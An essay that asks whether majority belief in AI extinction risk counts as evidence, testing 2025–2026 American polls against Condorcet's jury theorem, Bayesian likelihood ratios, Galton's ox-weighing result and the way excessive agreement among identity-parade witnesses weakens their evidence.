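# Is Majority Belief in AI Risk Evidence? Jury Theorems, Crowd Wisdom and Common Consent

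## Why a majority's belief might count as evidence

People have long treated wide agreement as a reason to believe something. Ancient philosophers cited the near-universal belief in gods as evidence that gods exist, which philosophers call a common consent argument. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet worked out conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. Whether a majority's belief is evidence is now a question about artificial intelligence (AI) too, because most American adults tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity or threaten its survival.

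One such poll came from the US political news outlet Politico in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online between September 13 and 15, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, took the figure as a sign of how much Americans dislike and fear AI, but warned against assuming that majority opinion on this issue is "a good proxy for reality". The Blaze, which is well to the right of Talking Points Memo, also cautioned that public belief does not make a thing true. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a line often credited to the novelist Anatole France, that a foolish thing remains foolish if 50 million people say it. It treats the fear of extinction as the latest in a run of mistaken panics.

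Other writers cite the majority's belief in support of their view. In an opinion piece about an earlier poll, in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, PJ Media (2023) wrote that "common sense Americans are reasonably concerned". The phrase implies that ordinary judgement is enough to see the danger, and that the poll reflects such judgement. This is more reasonable than the line from Anatole France suggests. The basic worry, that it may be unsafe to build something much cleverer than its builders, takes no technical training to follow. People also rely on majorities all the time. A visitor who asks five passers-by the way to the station, and hears "left" from four of them, is right to go left, because the passers-by probably know the town and would have said something else if the station were to the right. The two camps mainly disagree about whether Americans know AI in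 anything like that way.

A majority's belief may also matter politically. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the Politico figure alongside a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" on AI until there are rules. In a democracy, legislators have reason to attend to what most voters want, even when the voters are mistaken. This doesn't settle whether the 63% figure should make anyone more confident that the danger is real. Answering that question requires a way to measure evidence.

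### Measuring evidence

Take as the proposition at issue that AI, as developers are now building it, carries at least a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, and call it the danger hypothesis. The prior is the probability that someone gives this hypothesis before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects them most simply when one writes probabilities as odds:

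odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives the danger hypothesis a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague who has thought about the matter tells her the hypothesis is true. The reader thinks the colleague would say this with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis were true and 0.4 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 4 and the new probability is 1.5 / 5.5, or about 0.27.

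The colleague's sincerity does not affect the calculation. If she would announce a danger with probability 0.6 whether or not there was one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's probability should stay at 0.2. If she is more likely to announce a danger when there is none (0.6) than when there is one (0.4), the ratio is two thirds and the reader's probability should drop to about 0.14.

A colleague who raises the reader's probability from 0.2 to 0.27 is a poor proxy for reality, but she has still supplied some evidence. One can therefore accept the warning in Talking Points Memo and still hold that the poll is some evidence. The size of the likelihood ratio remains in dispute, as does whether it exceeds 1 at all. But the poll has 2,064 respondents, not one colleague, and many weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one. Condorcet's theorem is the classic account of when they do.

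### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet published the result in 1785, in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. It was the first of the jury theorems, mathematical results on how likely a majority is to be right, given assumptions about the voters. It concerns a choice between two options, such as "guilty" and "innocent", with each person voting for one. The theorem assumes that one option is correct whatever the voters think, so it does not apply to a vote between two flavours of ice cream. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind.

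The theorem has two conditions, set out in modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*:

- Competence is the probability that one person's judgement on a two-option question is correct. Every voter must have the same competence, and it must exceed one half.
- Independence means that, once the truth is given, one person's answer tells you nothing about another's. If the defendant is in fact guilty, learning that juror 1 voted "guilty" must leave the chances for juror 2 where they were.

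(Condorcet's own condition is that the voters' successes are independent of one another, without the clause about the truth. The difference does not matter so long as each person is equally reliable whichever option is true, as in all the examples here.)

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as that number grows without limit.

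Siscoe, in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works the smallest case. Three jurors each have competence 0.6. Jurors 1 and 2 are right and juror 3 is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Two other combinations have exactly two jurors right, and each has the same probability. All three jurors are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The four cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up: 3 × 0.144 + 0.216 = 0.648. Three mediocre jurors, voting by majority, do a little better than one. With 25 jurors the figure is 0.846. The same calculation for other sizes and other levels of competence gives these probabilities that the majority is right:

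| Number of voters | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 25 | 0.154 | 0.540 | 0.846 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | below 0.001 | 0.737 | above 0.999 |

The column for competence 0.4 shows the theorem in reverse. A voter who is right with probability 0.4 is wrong with probability 0.6, so the original proof still works with "right" and "wrong" swapped, and the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Tweney (2006) argues informally in a blog post, *the idiocy of crowds*, that ignorant voters make bad decisions, and worse ones the more of them there are. At a competence of exactly one half, the majority of an odd-numbered group is right half the time, whatever the group's size. A larger group magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so the size of a majority isn't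 reassuring until one knows whether its members' competence is above or below one half.

### Why the theorem holds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin with a bias towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of tosses that land on the favoured side approaches the coin's bias as the number of tosses grows. For voters with competence 0.6, the share of correct votes therefore approaches 60%, and the majority is right whenever that share is above 50%. Among 1,001 such voters, one expects about 601 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 15.5. The majority would be wrong only if the count fell some 100 votes below that, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations, which practically never happens. With competence 0.51, one expects about 511 correct votes, only ten above the halfway mark, and chance variation is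 often large enough to erase that lead, which is why the figures in that column rise so slowly.

The law of large numbers explains why the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, but it does not prove that every enlargement helps. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows that each enlargement helps by adding voters two at a time. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and they overturn a correct one if both are wrong. After common factors cancel, these two probabilities are in the ratio of a voter's chance of being right to their chance of being wrong, here 0.6 to 0.4. When the group grows from one voter to three, the chance of correcting a wrong majority is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and the chance of overturning a correct one is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference,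 0.048, is the increase in the majority's chance of being right, from 0.6 to 0.648.

Voters need not be equally competent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites later theorems in which voters differ in ability and the majority is still almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided that they vote independently and their average competence stays above one half.

### From majorities in general to one majority

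The 0.648 is how often three-juror majorities are right over many trials. Someone looking at a poll wants to know how likely this particular majority is to be right, given the votes cast. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) distinguishes these two probabilities. Fourteen advisers with competence 0.7 produce a correct majority with probability 0.938 (a fair coin breaks ties), but if they split 8 to 6, the probability that the eight are right is only 0.845.

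The odds form of Bayes's rule explains the drop. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds on it by p/(1 − p), where p is competence, and each vote against it divides the odds by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel, so a margin of d votes gives a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p) raised to the power d. Three jurors with competence 0.6 who split 2 to 1 therefore give a ratio of 1.5, the same as a single juror. If they are unanimous, the ratio is 1.5³ = 3.375. From even odds, a 2 to 1 majority is right with probability 0.6 and a unanimous one with probability 0.77. Splits happen 72% of the time and unanimity 28%, so the weighted average is again 0.648.

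These figures depend partly on even starting odds. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows that siding with the majority minimises error when the two options start out equally probable. For the reader who began at 0.2, a unanimous panel of three moves the odds from 1:4 to 3.375:4, a probability of about 0.46, so she should still think the danger hypothesis slightly more likely false than true. With enough independent voters, the majority's margin would outweigh her prior, or almost anyone's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting infallibility of large crowds as untenable and treats it as a reason to revise the theorem's premises.

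### Galton's ox

Popular writing on "the wisdom of crowds" often confuses Condorcet's theorem with a different effect, whose best-known example comes from the English statistician Francis Galton. In 1907 he described in *Nature* a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed the dressed weight of an ox, meaning the weight of its butchered carcass. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible tickets and ranked the other 787. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, nine pounds (0.8%) above the actual weight of 1,198. The arithmetic mean, which he gave in a later letter, was even closer, at 1,197 pounds. Many individual guesses were much further off, with a quarter below 1,162 pounds and another quarter above 1,236.

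The crowd did well because some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out in the average. If individual errors centre on zero with a standard deviation of 60 pounds, the average of 100 independent guesses has a standard deviation of 6 pounds, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If the ox had worn a thick coat that added 50 pounds to every guess, the average of even a million guesses would have been about 50 pounds too high.

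Averaging and majority voting can give opposite answers to the same question. Suppose the true risk of extinction from AI is 15%, and three people estimate it at 2%, 3% and 40%. Their average is 15%, which is correct. But if they vote on the danger hypothesis, which sets the threshold at one in ten, they wrongly reject it by two to one. The Politico respondents chose among verbal grades of risk and gave no percentages, so their answers can't be averaged as Galton averaged guesses of an ox's weight, and his result doesn't directly support trusting them.

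Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. But his competitors could see the ox, some were butchers and farmers, and the entry fee and hope of a prize gave them a reason to try. Weighing the ox afterwards also showed how accurate their guesses were. An online respondent who picks "moderate risk" pays no fee and can win no prize, and nobody can yet check the answer.

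### What to ask before trusting a majority

To draw a conclusion about AI from the 63%, we first have to settle what the respondents affirmed. Condorcet's theorem applies to one proposition with two answers, and it isn't obvious that a person who sees a "moderate risk" has accepted the danger hypothesis or anything equally definite. Once we fix a proposition, we can ask what the theorem would imply for a poll of this size if its conditions held, and whether that result would be credible.

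To assess competence, we need to know whether the public would answer differently if AI were dangerous than if it were safe. Independence is also in question, because the respondents share much of their information and their 2,064 answers may reflect far fewer separate judgements. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* calls independence perhaps the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to relax. How far it fails here depends on how much news coverage, films and other people shaped the respondents' answers.

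History is a check on the mathematics. Philosophers and theologians argued for centuries over what common consent proves, and past publics have feared, or failed to fear, technologies whose dangers are now better understood. The last question is how much evidence the majority's belief adds for someone who already knows what AI researchers and forecasters think, since some of the public may just be repeating them.

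## What the polls show most people believe

A jury theorem applies only when everyone votes on the same proposition, which must be either true or false. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters asked Americans different questions about AI and extinction: how large the risk is, whether extinction is likely, or how concerned they are. The alarmed share ranges from about a quarter of respondents to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. Anyone who cites "the majority" as evidence therefore has to say which majority they mean and what its members affirmed.

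### The Politico poll in full

Politico's respondents graded the risk in words. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the top three grades, which add up to the 63% in the headlines. Most press accounts left out the lower grades, which complete the picture:

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share | Share giving this answer or a graver one |
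|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Very small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | 85% |
| Unsure | 15% | |

Whether the poll shows a majority depends on which answers are added together. Counting "moderate" and all graver answers gives 63%, while counting only the graver answers gives 37%. If Politico had led with the second figure, it could have reported from the same data that fewer than four in ten Americans see a significant risk. Among the 85% who graded the risk, the median answer was "moderate".

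Politico's summary, which Common Dreams quotes, was that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure leaves out respondents who see a very small risk, though they also think AI could destroy humanity. Including them raises it to 78%.

The margin of error for the whole sample is plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. It measures how far the sample may differ by chance from American adults in general. An error of that size would not erase the majority at "moderate", but the margin doesn't measure what respondents meant by the word or whether they were right.

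Majorities of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters also saw at least a moderate risk, at 70% and 60% respectively. According to The Blaze's breakdown, 17% of each group chose "almost certain", and most of the gap comes from "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

### Four propositions

Reports on these polls tend to run four propositions together:

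- Extinction is possible. There is some chance, however small, that AI will wipe out humanity.
- The risk is serious. The chance is large enough, given what is at stake, to deserve real concern.
- Extinction is likely. AI will more probably than not wipe out humanity.
- I am worried. The speaker feels concern about AI and human survival.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely should also accept that it is possible and that the risk is serious. The reverse does not follow, since a person can think extinction is possible but put the chance at one in a million. Unlike these three claims, a statement of worry describes the speaker rather than AI.

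**Extinction is possible.** A large majority believes this, 78% in the Politico poll, but we learn very little from it because most people who dismiss the danger would also agree that the chance is above zero. The earlier poll that PJ Media cited was similar. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports an Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI "could threaten civilization". The headline dropped the "could" and replaced civilization with humanity's future. The 61% in 2023 and the 63% in 2026 can't show whether opinion moved, because a threat to civilization is a weaker claim than the destruction of humanity, and "could" is weaker than a moderate risk.

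**The risk is serious.** In the Politico poll, most people believe this if "serious" means "moderate", but not if it means "significant". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a later survey, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN, in *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, these people answered "high" or "very high". Their share is close to Politico's 37%, although the two polls used different scales.

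Far more of the ABC respondents saw a high risk of other harms from AI than of extinction: 73% for the hacking of secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for rising economic inequality. Evidently they did not rate every bad outcome the same out of general dislike. The partisan gap on extinction was wider than in the Politico poll, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans calling the risk high.

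**Extinction is likely.** Two polls asked about this and got very different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *AI can do a lot of things* (Android Central) reports a survey by Yahoo and the pollster YouGov in which 53% of adults said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

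The Yahoo survey came about seven months earlier, so a rise in alarm between the two can't explain the gap. The samples differ a little, since one covers registered voters and the other all adults. The wording probably matters more, because "destroy humanity" can mean ruining society or whatever makes people human, while "go extinct" is hard to take as anything but the end of the species.

Yahoo's respondents also gave answers that do not fit together well, which is another reason to doubt that 53% of Americans thought extinction more probable than not. They rated five statements about the future of AI, and a majority rated each one somewhat or very likely. These included that AI will never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it (63%). Since these shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have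 rated both as likely. Both could be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than themselves, but few people who had thought it through would expect both.

Perhaps many respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean "this could well happen", and so could apply it to several conflicting outcomes. Or perhaps some tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them. In either case, the 53% overstates how many people think AI will probably destroy humanity. The Politico poll had no option for "more likely than not", so it can't settle the question, but only 17% chose "almost certain". Most Americans seem not to think extinction from AI is likely.

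The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Significant harm may fall short of extinction, and a respondent who expects proper safeguards can agree with the statement without expecting any harm.

Large majorities also say they are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question contains three softening words, "could", "potentially" and "threaten", so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned".

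Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but such harm falls well short of extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 in which 73% worried that AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm to society, which also falls well short of extinction. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Someone can hold that view because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, without ever having thought about extinction.

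Headline writers often turn the other propositions into this one. Common Dreams reported the Politico result as showing that 63% of Americans "fear" the end of humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further, although the 63% had rated a risk, not their feelings. The summary above Landymore's article also describes most Americans as "buying" the warnings of AI leaders. When Politico asked about those warnings, about half of respondents thought the leaders were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) counts the "somewhat concerned" in the Quinnipiac poll as fearful.

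The next table lists the polls closest to the question of extinction, with a CBS News poll for comparison. The question wording follows the pollsters' or the press's accounts.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents affirmed | Share | Nearest proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, published October 21, 2026 | Over 2,500 Americans | There is a high or very high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | The risk is serious |
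| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30, 2026 | US adults | I am very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | I am worried |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 US adults | I worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most | I am worried |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The risk is serious |
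| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Extinction is likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 US adults | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Extinction is likely |

### Belief without priority

A majority that reports worry about AI cannot serve as a jury on whether AI is dangerous, because its members are describing their own feelings. If 1,500 people sincerely say they are worried, all of them are right about that, whether or not AI is dangerous. Their answers can at most suggest what they believe about AI, because worry and belief are only loosely linked. Some people who know the accident statistics are still nervous about flying.

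In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all voters called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who put AI in their top two and also called extinction likely. Most of the 6% therefore seem to care about AI for reasons other than extinction.

Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they do not see AI affecting their own lives. Resignation may also play a part. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, and said of the technology's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter who thinks nobody in Washington can prevent extinction has little reason to vote on it. Many respondents may also have had no settled view on extinction until the pollster asked, and formed one on the spot. The survey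 doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the last one is common, fewer of the 27% gave a considered judgement than the figure suggests.

Policy questions are no better as a measure of belief. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, but only 37% saw a significant or greater risk of destruction. So at least 11% of respondents favoured a pause without seeing that much risk. They may have thought a moderate risk was enough to justify a pause, or had other reasons for wanting one.

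### Why "moderate risk" is hard to mark right or wrong

Of the four propositions, "the risk is serious" is closest to what people usually argue about when they discuss the danger of AI, and the Politico majority affirmed a version of it. But Condorcet's theorem requires each vote to be correct or incorrect. Suppose an examiner knows everything about AI, including that the chance of extinction is 5%, and has to mark the answer "moderate risk" right or wrong. People who wouldn't carry an umbrella for a 5% chance of rain would still refuse to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. The examiner can't mark the answer without deciding which kind of comparison the respondent had in mind, and respondents will have had different ones.

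Two people who both put the chance at 5% may answer "very small" and "significant" without either making a mistake about AI. Two others may both say "moderate" even though they disagree greatly about AI, with one meaning 2% and the other 40%. Competence in Condorcet's sense, the probability of judging correctly, has no definite value for a judgement like this.

The Yahoo survey's blunter statement, that AI will destroy humanity, is a poor test of whether the danger is real, even though it will turn out either true or false. If the chance of extinction were 20%, the statement would probably be false, and a perfectly informed public would reject it by a huge majority while still being alarmed. A useful proposition has to put a number on the chance of extinction.

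### The danger hypothesis as a working proposition

The danger hypothesis, which sets its threshold at a one-in-ten chance of extinction, meets that need. The one-in-ten figure doesn't come from the polls. A much lower threshold, such as one in ten thousand, would make the hypothesis close to "extinction is possible", which many sceptics accept. A threshold of one half would make it "extinction is likely", which most Americans probably reject. One in ten lies between these and is near the figures some worried insiders give. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%.

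The hypothesis is still a statement about a probability, and waiting will not settle it the way weighing settled the question about Galton's ox. Humanity's survival would not refute it, any more than a roll of four refutes the claim that a die had a one-in-six chance of landing on six. One way to decide whether it is true is to ask whether someone who had all the evidence available today, and reasoned without error, would put the chance at one in ten or higher. Some philosophers doubt that a body of evidence always supports a single number. If they are right, the hypothesis may be neither true nor false when the evidence leaves the chance close to one in ten, though it can still be true or false when the evidence points to 50% or to 0.1%.

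The hypothesis also leaves open how AI would cause extinction, which fits the polls because respondents disagree about this. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The Android Central columnist, for example, insists that machinery is not intelligent, but he would have answered the Yahoo survey mostly as the majority did because he expects people to misuse AI as they misuse everything else.

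The simplest way to fit the Politico answers to the danger hypothesis is to count "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate" as votes for it, "very small" and "none" as votes against it, and "unsure" as an abstention. That gives 63% for, 22% against and 15% abstaining. This reading is generous to anyone using the poll as evidence of danger, and it has several drawbacks.

The largest uncertainty comes from the 26% who said "moderate", because nobody asked them for a number. If more than half of them meant a chance below 10%, support for the hypothesis would drop below 50% of the sample. Among those who gave a grade, the majority would disappear only if nearly four fifths of the "moderate" group meant that. The majority is therefore fairly robust if one excludes the unsure, but much less so if one counts them. Some people who answered "very small" may have meant 10% or more, which would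 raise support, but there are probably few of them.

The verdict also depends on the threshold. If a stronger hypothesis set the threshold so high that only "significant" and "almost certain" counted as votes for it, 37% would be for it and 48% against. Under a jury theorem, the same poll would then be evidence that the stronger hypothesis is false. The two results are consistent, because the chance could be above one in ten but below the higher threshold. But anyone who cites the poll as evidence for the danger hypothesis also has to accept it as evidence against the stronger one.

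Condorcet's theorem also does not account for strength of opinion. A respondent who thinks destruction is almost certain and one who thinks the risk is moderate each cast one vote, although their estimates of the probability may differ by a factor of nine.

Finally, the hypothesis is about AI as developers are now building it, while Politico asked what advanced AI could do eventually. Some respondents may have been thinking of machines that nobody will build for centuries. Others may have given a low grade because they expect governments to step in first, even though they might well accept that the present course is dangerous. We can't tell from the poll how many people were in either group, so 63% could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share who would accept the danger hypothesis if asked.

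## What the jury theorem would conclude from a poll

Suppose the Politico poll met the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, so that everyone who took a side had the same probability, slightly above one half, of judging the danger hypothesis correctly, and judged it independently of everyone else. The poll would then make the hypothesis practically certain, even for a reader who began as a firm sceptic. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and the calculation shows why they would be right to reject it.

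The theorem describes how often majorities are right, but a reader of the poll wants to know how probable the hypothesis is, given this vote. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, notes that this probability depends on whether the reader knows the exact count or only that most people said yes.

In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents (about 1,300 people) saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% (about 454) saw a very small risk or none. Leaving out the unsure, 1,754 people took a side. At competence 0.51, a group of that size produces a correct majority about 79% of the time and a wrong one about 19% of the time, with a few ties. Learning only that most people with a view accept the danger hypothesis therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. That would raise a prior of 1% to about 4%, a modest and believable effect.

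### The margin formula

The exact count calls for the rule already used for the three jurors. A vote in favour has probability p (the voter's competence) if the hypothesis is true and 1 − p if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), and each vote against cancels one vote in favour. If h people accept the hypothesis and k reject it, then

likelihood ratio = (p / (1 − p))ʰ⁻ᵏ

The votes enter the formula only through the margin, h − k, so for a given margin the total number of voters and the percentage in the majority make no difference. Condorcet had a version of this formula for someone who starts from even odds, and List extends it to any prior. Both versions assume that people are as good at recognising a danger as at recognising its absence. List shows that without this symmetry the margin is no longer enough to calculate the result.

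In his example, a jury of 12 votes unanimously for "guilty", and a body of 1,000 votes for "guilty" by 507 to 493. The formula has the surprising implication that the narrow vote is stronger evidence of guilt, because its margin is 14 votes and the jury's is 12. At competence 0.6, the likelihood ratio is about 130 for the unanimous jury and about 292 for the larger body.

Most people would trust the unanimous jury more, and they have a reason to. A thousand independent voters with competence 0.6 should split roughly 600 to 400. A count of 507 is six standard deviations below that, which is good reason to doubt that these voters have competence 0.6. At a competence of 0.507, which fits the split, the ratio is only about 1.5. The formula leaves out this doubt because it holds competence fixed when comparing the two votes. The omission matters a great deal for the Politico poll, where the majority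 is larger than the model predicts.

### Applying the formula to the Politico poll

A vote of 1,300 to 454 has a margin of 846. At competence 0.51, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds of the danger hypothesis by 0.51 / 0.49, or about 1.04, so all 846 together multiply them by about 500 trillion. A reader who had given the hypothesis a probability of 1% would end up with odds of about 5 trillion to 1 in its favour, and one who had started at one in a billion would end up at about 500,000 to 1.

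Small changes to the count make no practical difference. Politico published whole percentages, so the numbers of people are approximate, but moving ten people to the other side changes the ratio only by a factor of about 2. If we count all the unsure as votes against, the margin falls to about 536 and the ratio is still 2 billion. List calculates that, at this competence and with a prior of 1%, a margin of 288 is enough for 99.9% confidence. Politico's original margin is nearly three times that. By the same calculation, if 150 million people voted on the danger hypothesis and it won by 288 votes, we should be 99.9% sure that it was true.

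The conclusion doesn't need a competence as high as 0.51, either. At 0.503 the ratio is about 26,000, which raises a prior of 1% to 99.6%. At 0.497 the ratio is about 26,000 to 1 against the hypothesis. Anyone relying on the formula would have to know which of these two competences was closer to the truth. It's hard to imagine how anyone could measure the public's competence on human extinction so finely, since there are no past cases to test it on.

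The formula also gives more certainty as more people are polled, even if the proportions stay the same. The full survey covered 12,407 adults in six countries, according to the Russian news item *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* on 72news.ru. If all of them had split as the Americans did, the margin would be about 5,090 and the ratio about 10⁸⁸. For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

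For the stronger hypothesis, only "significant" and "almost certain" count as votes in favour. The same respondents reject it by 48% to 37%, or about 991 people to 764, a margin of 227. With competence still at 0.51, the likelihood ratio is about 8,800 to 1 against the hypothesis. A reader who starts from even odds should be 99.99% sure that it is false.

Together, the two verdicts would make it nearly certain that the chance of extinction lies between one in ten and the higher threshold, even though each respondent is wrong 49% of the time. A reader would be 99.99% sure that the chance was below the higher threshold, although nobody could state that number, because it is whatever respondents meant by "significant".

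### The model fails its own check

Weak signals add up when they are independent. A casino with a very small edge on each bet can be confident of a profit over a year. So it is no objection to the calculation that it draws a strong conclusion from weak evidence. A better objection is that the poll results don't look like what voters with weak, independent signals would produce.

If the danger hypothesis is true and everyone has competence 0.51, about 51% of the 1,754 people who took a side should have accepted it. That is about 895 people, with a standard deviation of about 21. The actual number was 1,300, or 74%, which is about 19 standard deviations higher. If the hypothesis is false, about 49% should have accepted it by mistake, and the actual number is 21 standard deviations above that. On either assumption, the probability of a split this lopsided is below one in 10⁸⁰.

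The figure of 5 × 10¹⁴ is therefore a ratio between two probabilities that are both practically zero. Imagine a bag with two coins, one that lands heads 51% of the time and one that does so 49% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it 1,754 times and gets 1,300 heads. By the formula, the evidence favours the 51% coin by 500 trillion to one, but anyone watching would conclude that the coin was neither of the two, or that something was wrong with the tossing.

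Raising competence to 0.74 makes the model fit the poll, because about 74% of people should then accept a true hypothesis, as they did. But each vote in the margin then multiplies the odds by about 2.8 instead of 1.04, which raises the likelihood ratio to about 10³⁸⁴ and makes the absurd conclusion far more extreme.

Inferring a competence of 0.74 from the 74% who agree also assumes that the danger is real, which the poll was supposed to establish. If the danger hypothesis is false, a competence of 0.26 fits the split just as well, because people who are wrong 74% of the time would accept the hypothesis 74% of the time. The same poll could come from a public that usually recognises a real danger or from one that usually falls for an imaginary one, so we can't infer competence from the share who agree.

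Raising competence to 0.74 doesn't fit the other question either. Those who took a side on the stronger hypothesis split 56% to 44%, but a competence of 0.74 predicts 74% to 26%. People may judge that question less well, with a competence of about 0.56. But if we can choose a new competence for every question after seeing the answers, the model will always match the overall share, so checking it against that share no longer tests it.

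### When agreement is too strong

When people agree more than independent judgement would produce, it suggests that something else influenced their answers. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly this suspicion can outweigh the evidence that agreement provides. One of their cases is the police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people that includes the suspect.

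Based on an experiment with staged crimes, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time. They also assumed that mistaken witnesses choose at random, so a witness picks an innocent suspect from a parade of six about 13% of the time. They then allowed a 1% chance that the police had run the parade badly, for example by surrounding the suspect with people who did not match the description. In such a parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

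Starting from an even chance of guilt, these figures give the following probabilities that the suspect is guilty, when every witness has picked the suspect:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Parade certainly fair | 1% chance of a biased parade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.59 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |

If there is a 1% chance that the parade is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and then falls. Human memory is unreliable enough that ten witnesses at a fair parade would almost never all pick the same person, even a guilty one. Each has a 0.52 chance of picking a guilty suspect, so the chance that all ten do is about 0.14%. At a biased parade it is about 35%. Ten identifications in a row therefore raise the probability that the parade was biased from 1% to about 83%, and identifications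 at a biased parade carry no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues find that even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They see the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

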